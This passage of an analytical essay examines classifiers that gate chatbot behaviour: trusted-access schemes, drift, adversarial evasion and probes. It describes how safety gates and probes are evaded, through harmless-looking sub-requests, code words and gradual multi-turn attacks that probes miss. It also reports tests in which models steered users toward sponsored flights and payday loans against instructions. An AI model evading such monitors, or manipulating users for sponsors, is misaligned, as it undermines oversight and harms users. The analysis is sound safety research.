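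Biology has the same problem in a milder form. Nearly all the people who ask how to troubleshoot an experiment with a respiratory virus are researchers, many of them working on vaccines, but OpenAI still restricts this help for the general public. Most biological instructions can't cause harm without a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas working malicious code can do damage the same day. But the worst outcome in biology is so bad that a company can justify many more false positives there.

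An attacker can also divide a plan into requests that are each harmless. OpenAI calls this "mosaic" risk and describes it as under-studied. It considers the most serious cyber threats to be sustained campaigns, not single acts. The company tracks each account's risk over time and may send an account for human review. As in the teacher's conversation, an account's history contains information that no single message does. But a professional who tests companies' defences will also build up an alarming history.

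### Asking who the user is

If the missing information is about the user, a developer can ask for it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched with GPT-5.3-Codex, lets people verify their identity and gives approved users more help with work such as testing defences or reverse-engineering malware. Companies can apply on behalf of whole teams.

In the example of the 1,000 identical requests, suppose that 700 of the 990 defenders join the scheme and one of the ten attackers gets in. A gate that allows the request only for members turns away 290 defenders and helps one attacker. Refusing everyone would turn away all 990 defenders, and allowing everyone would help all ten attackers. The detector is unchanged, but the scheme has split a group that was 1% attackers into members, about 0.14% of whom are attackers, and non-members, about 3% of whom are attackers. Each group can then have its own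 threshold.

OpenAI has since added more levels of access. In April 2026 it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, for vetted security companies and researchers. With Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI planned to open the most advanced security work to a group of testers first and to other defenders later, through an access level called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says individual members must also turn on stronger account protection. Otherwise, someone with a stolen login could use its owner's trusted access.

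The biology scheme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is stricter about who can join. It is for organisations, and OpenAI reviews both the institution and the intended use. Limiting access to organisations probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, where people working alone find many flaws. Members of both schemes are still monitored, and neither scheme permits the most dangerous kinds of help.

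Verification establishes a name and perhaps an employer, which are only clues to intent. OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious person might gain trusted access, and that a banned user could return under a new identity. An attacker may also be an employee with excellent credentials. Some honest users will stay in the group with the stricter threshold, such as a hobbyist without an employer, a student in a country that OpenAI considers high-risk, or a researcher who does not want to hand over identity documents. As other users get verified and leave that group, it looks more suspicious.

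Verification also doesn't help people who don't know they need it. The programmer tidying up a user interface is unlikely to have thought of applying for a cybersecurity scheme. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its guide for developers who build on its models, warns that legitimate security work may occasionally be flagged and that access may be limited during a review. OpenAI expects this to affect "only a small portion of traffic". If a company's product depends on the model, a review prompted by one customer could interrupt service to many others. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that it can restrict only the customer whose activity was flagged.

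## How language, policy and deliberate evasion degrade a classifier

OpenAI's published recall figures for its biology and cybersecurity gates describe one version of the software on one set of texts. Even if the software stays the same for months, people find new things to talk about, words acquire new meanings, companies rewrite their policies, and some users learn what triggers the gates. Drift is any such change that makes a classifier less accurate.

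### New inputs, new meanings and new rules

In early 2020 many advertisers added "coronavirus" to their lists of blocked words to avoid news of illness and death. The word soon appeared in articles about almost everything, often only as background. Oracle's *Brand safety, suitability, and responsible media* (2022) reports that 76% of content containing the word met the company's safety standard, so by that standard blocking the word was right only 24% of the time. Oracle set the standard and sold a replacement for word lists that took context into account, so it had an interest in a high figure. But the word had plainly become a poor sign of distressing content, although neither its meaning nor the advertisers' rule had changed.

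A word can also change its meaning. "Gammon" used to mean just a kind of ham, but it became a political insult in Britain. A classifier trained on older text may mistake an abusive post for a remark about food. An advertiser that blocks "dope" to avoid content about drugs also blocks harmless content, because younger people use the word as praise.

A policy change can make a correct label wrong even when the text stays the same. When OpenAI stopped blocking adverts by default beside requests for medical advice, a classifier that still blocked all of those adverts would have started producing false positives. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that platforms often change their moderation policies without announcing it. Outsiders then can't tell whether a surprising decision reflects an error or a new rule.

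Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, give the usual formal distinction between two kinds of drift. If X is the text and y its correct label, "virtual" drift changes p(X), the mix of texts that arrive, while "real" drift changes p(y | X), the correct label for a given text. The coronavirus articles are virtual drift, and a policy change is real drift. A new meaning is harder to categorise, because the same sentence may need a different label although nobody has changed the policy.

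The distinction affects the repair. After virtual drift, the old labels are still correct and developers only need to add recent examples. After a policy change, someone has to find and correct the old labels that the new policy has made wrong. If a classifier instead takes a written policy as input each time it runs, its owner can edit the policy without retraining the classifier.

### How fast the scores fall

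Justen and colleagues measured drift using 256,173 reader comments sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected about 6.5% of them. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equal number from the whole period, then tested both on the same later comments.

| Month of test comments | F1, trained on the first year | F1, trained on the whole period |
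|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The first classifier lost 0.182 in seven months. Its sharpest drop came in March, when many comments began to include words such as "corona" and "Maskenpflicht" (mask mandate). It could not use these words because it worked from a fixed list of 3,000 common words and word pairs.

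The second classifier also got worse, so old training data does not explain the whole loss. The later comments may have been harder to judge. But only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test period, so it was partly out of date too. The gap between the two classifiers, which grew from 0.038 to 0.099, is probably the better measure of the effect of ageing.

The comparison also shows how an ordinary test can overstate a classifier's performance. Developers usually mix all their data and set aside a random part for testing, so the test contains the same news events as the training data. Over the whole test period, the classifier trained on mixed data scored 0.632 and the one that had to classify later articles scored 0.590, so a newspaper that relied on the first figure would have expected better results than it got.

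In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks. Classifiers' scores fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but by little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so training data from 2020 still includes the words of 2019. They also cite a study of Italian tweets in which a more advanced language model's score fell by 0.227 within six months. *HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful vocabulary over more than a century, likewise cites consistent findings that performance drops sharply on text written long before or after the training data.

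The effect on large language models is less clear. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. The paper attributes such declines to models relying on older associations between words. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it could have included the newer uses.

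A fall in the base rate, the share of posts that were hateful, explains most of GPT-4o's decline. One small model in the study never correctly identified a hateful post, and its scores on the other posts imply that the base rate fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. A lower base rate reduces precision, which in turn reduces F1. The published scores also imply that GPT-4o's recall was about 81% in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. If recall and the false positive rate had both stayed the same, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63.

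The study's other experiment avoids this problem. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined term that kept the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. Any rewording might have caused some of these changes, but a classifier that gives different answers to two sentences with the same meaning is unreliable whatever the cause.

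### New formats and new topics

A text can also differ from the training data because the product around the classifier has changed. Chatbots now often retrieve documents and add them to the conversation before they answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested how this affects guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's prompts or replies for unsafe content. Adding documents changed an average of 10.9% of decisions on prompts, with a range of 3% to 24% across guardrails. Most of the changes were from right to wrong.

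Confidence scores can also become less reliable when the input format changes. *UniGuard* (2026) presents the same safety cases as single prompts, replies, conversations and records of what an AI agent did. Every public guardrail tested had a calibration error above 30 percentage points on at least one format that was new to it. A company that chose its threshold for single messages would therefore have to choose it again before using the same guardrail on records of an agent's actions.

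New topics may do less damage. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen risk topics from the training data and then tested the classifier on them. It performed well on three, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, so they were probably similar in style, whereas new topics in real traffic often bring new vocabulary.

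### When people adapt to the gate

Unlike the changes described so far, adversarial drift is a response to the classifier itself. *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) studied malicious software, which its makers alter to evade detectors. Baqazi's lecture slides of the same title summarise adversarial drift as changes designed to evade the classifier now or to make evasion easier later. Attackers can make later evasion easier by planting examples in the new data used to retrain a classifier.

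Email spam was an early example of this pattern. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers defeated the first filters by adding harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When the filters adapted, the spammers found new tricks. The paper points out that ordinary methods for handling drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier.

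They therefore treat classification as a game. The adversary can change an item x into x′ at a cost W(x, x′), and gains ΔU if the classifier then lets it through. The adversary makes the change only when:

W(x, x′) < ΔU

A spammer will misspell a few words but won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells anything. The classifier's designer can work out which changes are worthwhile for the spammer and train the classifier to expect them. In the model, each side knows what the other stands to gain or lose. This is rarely true in practice, though both can often guess.

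*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea to people who aren't necessarily doing anything wrong. If a school favours children from homes with many books, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In the formal game, "Jury" publishes a classifier and "Contestant" may then alter the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will alter an input that would otherwise be rejected if a change with a cost below 2 would get it accepted. Jury aims to classify the original input correctly.

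In an invented example, a video site withholds adverts from videos whose transcripts score 60 or more out of 100 for violence. A creator earns $20 from a video that carries adverts, and can lower its score by re-recording some words, at $1 per point, without changing what the video shows. A video that scores 70 needs to lose 11 points, which costs $11 and leaves the creator with a $9 profit. At 78, the change costs $19 and the profit is $1. At 79, it costs $20, so the creator has nothing to gain and leaves the video as it is.

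Suppose there are ten violent videos at every score from 60 to 100. At first the gate catches all 410. After the creators adapt, the 190 that scored from 60 to 78 all score 59, and recall falls to 54%. The cluster just below the threshold is a warning sign, but it would be less obvious if the creators didn't know the exact threshold.

The site could respond by lowering the threshold to 41. Changing a violent video that scores 60 so that it scores 40 would cost $20, which is no longer worthwhile. The gate would catch every violent video again, but harmless videos that score between 41 and 59 would also lose their adverts unless their creators paid up to $19 for changes, so the new threshold is accurate only if those creators pay.

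*Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper that credits Dalvi and colleagues as pioneers, gives a similar example from banking. Fraudsters who find that a very large payment attracts attention can switch to frequent smaller ones.

Keeping a classifier secret helps only to a degree. Hardt and colleagues note that its details may leak, and that outsiders can often infer them from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that people will still try to adapt when they don't know the rule. They may change the wrong things, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. Relying on evidence that is hard to fake is usually better. A spammer can easily replace a word, but a message meant to spread a malicious link is useless without the link.

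### Who adapts, and why

People whose posts keep disappearing have a reason to use substitute words. Someone who wants to discuss drugs might call them sweets. The intended readers have to understand the substitute, and by the time it is widely understood, the moderators can learn it too. If they add "sweets" to a word list, they will also block confectioners' posts. A classifier that reads the whole post can often tell the two uses apart, but only if its developers know that people use the word to mean drugs.

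Substitutes may work best where developers have paid least attention. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guardrails under deliberate attack held up better on the most severe risk categories than on milder ones. Their performance also varied widely between categories, and they generally had much higher precision than recall, so they missed unsafe content more often than they flagged harmless content.

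To earn advertising money, a disreputable site can leave its articles unchanged and conceal from advertisers which site is selling the space. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) describes how this works. An advertising exchange gives each approved publisher a seller number. A company that owns several sites may reasonably use one number for all of them, which is called pooling. In "dark pooling", unrelated sites share a number, so space on a false news site can look as if it belongs to a respectable one. The brand-safety tool may then rate the respectable site correctly while the advert runs on the false news site.

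The industry had introduced two public files to prevent such deception. In one, each site lists the exchanges that may sell its space, and in the other, each exchange lists its sellers. Vekaria and colleagues compared these files for 669 misinformation sites and thousands of popular ones. They found about 79,000 pools, which are groups of sites that share a seller number, and 11% of them included at least one misinformation site. They also recorded the advertising traffic on the misinformation sites and confirmed that these were using 297 pools on 38 exchanges.

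Adverts from 55 reputable brands, including Nike and Microsoft, appeared on the misinformation sites. Most of the brands the researchers contacted did not know this, although several were paying for a brand-safety service. Sites in a dark pool were nearly 20% more likely to attract such brands than other misinformation sites. This correlation may not be causal, since sites that pool may also have more visitors or better business connections.

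Not every irregularity was deliberate. Among ordinary sites of similar popularity, 65% listed at least one seller number that did not exist, compared with 83% of misinformation sites. Because such errors are common, deception is harder to notice. The exchanges and networks between sites and advertisers also have little reason to correct them. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) argues that preventing dark pooling would reduce the amount of advertising space networks trade.

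People in distress may have a different motive for being vague. Someone who mentions suicide and receives a helpline number instead of a conversation might write more vaguely the next time, and has more reason to if the system can also alert a parent or the police. This is a conjecture based on incentives. The Ash user's private code is consistent with it, but people also use codes because plain words are painful. Tests with invented hints of suicidal thoughts can't settle the question either, because a person who has learned to be vague may write exactly like one who always was.

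A company could test this conjecture by introducing a helpline banner for some users before others and comparing how the two groups describe distress in later conversations. If the conjecture is right, people annoyed by a gate's many false positives also learn which words to avoid, and some of them may need help later. Unlike a spammer, a user who evades this gate is the person most likely to be harmed when it fails to detect distress.

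### Keeping a classifier up to date

The simplest remedy is to retrain on recent data and discard old data, which Justen and colleagues call a sliding window. People still have to label some of the new cases, and since they can't label them all, developers have to decide which ones.

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, tested how much a few expert labels help. They used 1.1 million software files submitted for scanning over two and a half years, and retrained their detector every week. With labels from commercial anti-virus programs alone, the detector caught 72% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Ten expert reviews a day raised this to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%. The researchers simulated the experts using scan results from at least eight months later. When they made the simulated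 experts fallible, the detector still caught 82% with 80 reviews a day.

A small team can do eighty reviews a day. That covered about 7% of the files, but it would be a negligible share of a large chatbot's traffic. Software files also differ from conversations in that an expert can eventually establish what a program does.

The choice of files mattered as much as their number. Experts reviewed files that the detector had labeled harmless, while confident detections went into the training data without review. This caught 17 percentage points more malicious files than the common method of reviewing the files a model is least certain about. A new disguise may make a detector confidently wrong rather than uncertain.

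Many companies instead review only what the gate flags. Suppose 500 conversations a month are sensitive and 50 of them use a new code phrase. The gate catches the other 450. Nobody reads the 50 it missed, so the company retrains the gate with those 50 labeled harmless. If half of the sensitive conversations later use the phrase, recall falls to 50%. Reviewers would see fewer flags and might conclude that fewer people were in trouble. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier detector of malicious web code that retrained on its own output in this way and proved unworkable.

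A fresh random sample of all traffic, including unflagged cases, breaks this loop. A second model may also help by picking out unflagged cases that look like mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict when a guardrail was wrong, including on kinds of data they had not seen. The most consistent method was right 10 to 26 percentage points more often than trusting the guardrail. The benefit generally shrank as the guardrail became more accurate, so the method helps least with the rare errors of a good guardrail.

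Developers also need new tests. A classifier that doesn't change will get the same score on a fixed test set every year, however badly it performs on current traffic. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found that models' rankings on four fixed hate-speech tests did not predict their rankings on the dated Reddit posts. The correlations were slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, but with so few models the true correlations could easily be zero. An old test set is still useful for checking that a new version can do what the previous one could, as long as someone corrects the labels whenever the policy changes.

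Even a test with recent cases can overstate a classifier's detection rate if the classifier was trained on labels that were not yet available when those cases appeared. When Miller and colleagues trained their detector on labels that became available only months after each file appeared, measured detection rose from 72% to 91%. No company could have reached 91% at the time, because nobody yet knew which of the newest files were malicious.

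## What classifier errors mean for behaviour that depends on context

Retraining and human review reduce the number of cases a gate misses, but some always remain. A company that makes a behaviour depend on a gate should ask whether the behaviour would be acceptable in those cases. Even a mediocre gate does some good if it would be. Otherwise, the company is relying entirely on the gate's recall, which it may never have measured.

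The effect of a missed detection depends on what the classifier is used for. If it is used to add help, such as a helpline number, a miss leaves the person about where they would have been without the classifier. A miss by a classifier meant to hold back something risky exposes the person to a risk that the company created.

A behaviour can be acceptable under this test even if classifier misses cause some harm. Every safeguard fails sometimes, so a company that required harmlessness might have to withdraw most useful products. The rule for setting thresholds already balances misses against false alarms. This test adds the options of dropping the behaviour or changing it so that each miss does less harm.

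### Four behaviours

| Behaviour | Harm of a miss | Harm of a false alarm | Can the harm be undone? | Who notices a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert under an answer | Usually distress; worse if it sells a loan to someone in debt | Lost revenue | Usually, unless the user buys | The user, who may not know the rule |
| Sponsored suggestion inside an answer | A bad decision based on advice that seemed neutral | Lost revenue | Only if the user finds out in time | Probably nobody |
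| Flirtatious persona | Sexual attention to a child, or deeper dependence in a lonely adult | An adult feels rejected or has to prove their age | Often not | Perhaps a parent, much later |
| Detailed biology help | At worst, help with a weapon | A researcher loses time | At worst, no | Possibly nobody until the damage is done |

An advert for a meal kit under the widow's dinner plan might upset her, but she can dismiss it. Other adverts could do more damage. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a hypothetical chatbot funded by adverts. They mentioned casino promotions for users who had disclosed gambling problems and predatory financial products for users in debt. The researchers added the risk of adverts for conversion therapy reaching queer users.

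OpenAI's rules on advertisers limit such harm by banning betting adverts everywhere in ChatGPT, so a user whose gambling problem the classifier misses should not see one. But OpenAI may still let a casino advertise hotel stays. If the company closed that gap and also kept out lenders, most misses would be merely unpleasant.

A sponsored suggestion inside an answer is much harder to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of a book catalogue as "sponsored" and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the share rose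 to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of those participants reported noticing any steering.

When the researchers warned people and marked the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a significant reduction. About a third of participants had kept their book instead of taking a dollar, and learning afterwards which books were sponsored lowered that share by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Books are a low-stakes purchase, but a company could not count on users to report sponsored suggestions in conversations about debt or illness. OpenAI rules out such suggestions by promising that adverts do not influence answers.

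Suppose a chatbot has a flirtatious persona that switches off when software recognises that a user is a child. If the software recognises 95% of 200,000 under-age users, the persona would flirt with the other 10,000, and probably with the same ones every day, because an error in estimating someone's age tends to persist. A company could avoid most of this by leaving the persona off until a user proves they are an adult, though adults would give up some privacy.

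Biology requests vary too much for one rule to cover them all. Explaining cell division is acceptable for any user, but giving instructions for a weapon is not, so companies forbid it even for vetted users. Restricting access matters most for advanced laboratory work between these extremes, where asking who the user is can protect against some of the classifier's misses.

### Defaults and graded responses

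OpenAI uses opposite defaults for conversations and advertisers. A conversation may carry adverts unless the software finds a reason to exclude it, so adverts appear even when a user is in a kind of distress that nobody anticipated. A bank or clinic may not advertise unless OpenAI has approved it, and an advert that the review systems cannot evaluate does not run. This keeps out kinds of advertiser that nobody anticipated.

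OpenAI could also switch adverts off by default and permit them only when somebody is clearly shopping. In the invented example of 1,000 conversations, 50 are sensitive and a gate with 80% recall misses ten of them. If five of the 50 are also shopping requests, like the one for a budgeting app from the man behind on his rent, the shopping rule would allow adverts in at most those five. If the original gate also checked those five and caught 80%, one would remain, though they may be harder than average to catch.

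The lost revenue might be modest. SE Ranking found adverts on about a quarter of commercial prompts, while the simulated accounts in the academic audit received fewer than three adverts per 100 conversations. The two studies used different prompts, so they are only rough evidence that most of the money comes from shopping anyway.

A gate can also choose among several responses instead of switching a behaviour on or off. Suppose a full laboratory protocol is worth 10 units to an honest researcher and does 100 units of harm if given to a malicious user, while a general explanation is worth 7 units and does 5 units of harm. If the system can only give the protocol or refuse, it should give the protocol when the chance of bad intent is below about 9%. If it can also give the explanation, it should give the protocol below about 3%, give the explanation between about 3% and 58%, and refuse above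 that.

The middle option, an explanation, helps here because it keeps most of the protocol's value and little of its harm. If it kept half of each, it would never beat both alternatives. Grading also adds thresholds, each of which needs reliable scores. Users may not notice that an answer is weaker, as happened when Codex switched models.

### Leaving the judgement to the model

Instead of using a separate classifier, a company can train the model that writes the answer to judge the context itself. The model reads the conversation and can adjust its tone as well as refuse. Ash's chatbot recognised a private code for self-harm that its classifier missed. But a model that has been given something to sell has a conflict of interest when it judges the context.

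Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. The instructions encouraged but did not require each model to favour sponsoring airlines. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 28% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 83%.

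The models responded to context, recommending the sponsored flight on average to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. But they were hard to control. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time even when the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans in 71% of cases.

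Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the loan test with models told to promote payday lenders and a user who described financial distress. Ten open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers counted any mention of a lender as promotion, so a warning against one would also count. They put this error below 2% after checking 30 replies, which is too few to show that. Even if they found no errors in those 30, the true rate could be about 10%, though an error of that size would not change the conclusion.

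These experiments measured models' default behaviour, not how well a company could train them to hold back. They still give a good reason to keep the gate separate, because a separate classifier never receives the instruction to sell, and its owner can test it and change its threshold without changing the model.

### Classifiers that use the model's internal state

A probe, which is an activation classifier like those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, adds very little computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Even a small separate language model needs several orders of magnitude more to process the same token.

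*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes at Google DeepMind with language models prompted to detect cyberattacks. The first three columns below show false positive rates, and the last three show miss rates.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts | Harmless security questions | Harmless long conversations about security | Short attack prompts | Attacks in very long prompts | Attacks that emerge over several turns |
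|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short malicious request barely changes the average when there are hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe solved that problem by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest result. It still missed about twice as many gradual attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a serious weakness for any gate that has to recognise a situation from scattered remarks, although the tests covered only cybersecurity.

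The best results came from a cascade in which the probe decided clear cases and sent the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was wide. The weighting treated a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a miss, which suits a coding assistant but would be a strange choice for a classifier meant to protect children.

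*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) also favours internal signals, reporting that probes detected risk in AI agents' actions more reliably than guard models' outputs did. But if the model has misunderstood a message, the activations that the probe uses may reflect the same misunderstanding.

### When the gate and the model make the same mistake

Suppose a user hints at a gambling problem, and the gate misses the hint. The company may hope that the model will notice it and answer with care. If both have the same miss rate m, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of such messages that both miss is:

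m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each check misses 10% of cases (m = 10%) and their errors are independent, both miss the same 1% of cases, so the second check catches 90% of what the first misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both miss about 6% of cases, and the second check catches only about 40% of what the first misses.

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. At 92% accuracy, a second model would therefore repeat about 62% of the first one's mistakes. Judging answers is a different task from detecting distress, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

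Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten smaller judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4.

Buying the second model from another company may not solve this. The leading models shared about as many errors across companies as within one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs.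 LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated too, so cascades gained little.

Some shared errors occur because the user's message contains no sign of danger, and adding more classifiers will not fix these. But difficulty does not seem to explain most of the overlap among leading models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for the smaller models, the correlation among leading models on the main test barely changed. Pairs of one leading and one smaller model had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker second check can add more new information than a strong one, though it may also add more false alarms.

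The most independent safeguards do not depend on understanding the message. A ban on betting adverts protects a user who hinted at a gambling problem even if the gate and the model both missed the hint. Similarly, identity checks for advanced security work can fail, but not because a sentence was confusing.

### Gate the adverts or leave them out

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no adverts. It argued in *Claude is a space to think* that people reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine, and that "an appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal, though it did not publish the share. If the share is large, a classifier meant to keep adverts out of these conversations has more of them to catch, whereas in a product without adverts no classifier error can put an advert in one.

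Anthropic's stronger argument against adverts would hold even if the classifier made no errors. When a user complains of bad sleep, a company paid by advertisers has a reason to look for something to sell. Adverts beside the answer would also reward the company for keeping people talking, although a short conversation may be the most useful one. Anthropic expects these incentives to grow as a company comes to depend on advertising revenue. OpenAI's history offers some support for this. It relaxed its rule on medical, legal and financial conversations within months, and it now plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

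Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells subscriptions and business contracts and has advertised Claude as the chatbot without adverts. It concedes that other companies might reasonably decide differently, and that adverts users choose to see might avoid some of its concerns.

OpenAI's best argument for adverts, made in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), is that they give more people access with fewer limits, including people who would otherwise have a worse chatbot or none. The company promises to keep answers independent of adverts, not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and always to offer a way to avoid adverts. Free users can already turn them off if they accept fewer daily messages. Pooja Iyer, who studies advertising, makes a similar economic argument in University of Colorado Boulder's *Prompt response*, comparing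 chatbots with newspapers that could not have survived on subscriptions alone. She also wonders which adverts someone who uses ChatGPT as a therapist would see.

On this view, a few upsetting adverts may be acceptable in exchange for free access, particularly if the gate improves. So far the adverts pay for only a little of that access. At August's rate of $1 billion a year, they bring in less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. But the advertising business was under 200 days old and growing quickly.

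Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. A low miss rate on random conversations would favour OpenAI, as would higher free limits paid for by adverts. Rising misses, or further exceptions to the placement rules, would favour Anthropic. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define a measure that could test whether answers stay independent. For the same user and context, it is:

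commercial influence = chance of recommending a product with the commercial intervention − chance without it

OpenAI could leave adverts off for a random group of free users, then compare the answers each group gets and the time each spends in ChatGPT. A difference near zero would support OpenAI's promise. But both groups would use the same model, so the experiment would not show whether advertising had changed how OpenAI trained it. Testing Anthropic's concern about incentives would require evidence collected over years.

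An accurate gate therefore addresses only the objection about sensitive conversations. If that were the only objection, it would be a reasonable compromise to keep adverts off by default, limit them to shopping and exclude lenders. For someone who fears what advertising will do to the company, running no adverts is the more reliable policy, although it disadvantages people who cannot pay.

### Where the comparison with advertising fails

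The error rate that advertisers tolerate shouldn't set the standard for chatbot users, because errors can harm users more. A car company is embarrassed when its advert runs beside an extremist video, but a child who receives sexual messages, or a person in crisis who receives a loan offer, may suffer lasting harm. Chatbot companies also have less incentive to prevent errors than advertisers' vendors do, because advertisers pay their vendors, while the people harmed when a chatbot's classifier misses something often don't pay for the service.

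Other differences should make chatbots' gates more accurate. A word list may be applied only to a page's address, whereas a chatbot company has the whole exchange and can run a stronger model on doubtful cases. If someone asks how long a man with cancer would live, the chatbot can also ask whether the man is a character in a story, which no classifier can do with a web page. These advantages help only if the company uses them, and in the tests on long conversations, models often failed to use earlier messages that were available to them.

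Nobody can rate a chatbot conversation in advance, and a correction made the next day comes too late to help the only person involved.

### What an operator should publish

A company should first publish its definitions, with borderline examples and its decision on each. Meta has said that it will not use conversations about health, political views or sexual orientation for advertising, but *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) points out that questions remain about how Meta will handle those topics. OpenAI's placement policy is much more detailed, but would be even more useful if it included cases like the man with the rent arrears.

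The company should also publish recall, measured on a random sample of real traffic that includes unflagged conversations, with a margin of error, a date and the version of the gate. It should report recall separately for plain statements and gradual hints, because a single average would hide differences between them. The selected probe at Google DeepMind, for example, missed 3% of attacks in very long prompts but 26% of those that emerged over several turns. If the company relies on the model as a second check, it should report how often the gate and the model both fail on the same conversation.

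Reviewers should break down false positive rates by language and by group, since word lists have flagged ordinary stories about gay and bisexual people. They would need about 2,300 harmless conversations from each group to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% for one from 2% for another. Companies often do not know which group a user belongs to and should not guess. They could recruit volunteers, or test pairs of messages that differ only in one detail, such as whether a woman mentions her husband or her wife.

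Users need a way to appeal. When the gate blocks a researcher's request, the researcher should receive a notice, a human review and a deadline for the answer. The company should also publish how many appeals succeed. Users also need a way to report that an honest advert appeared in the wrong conversation.
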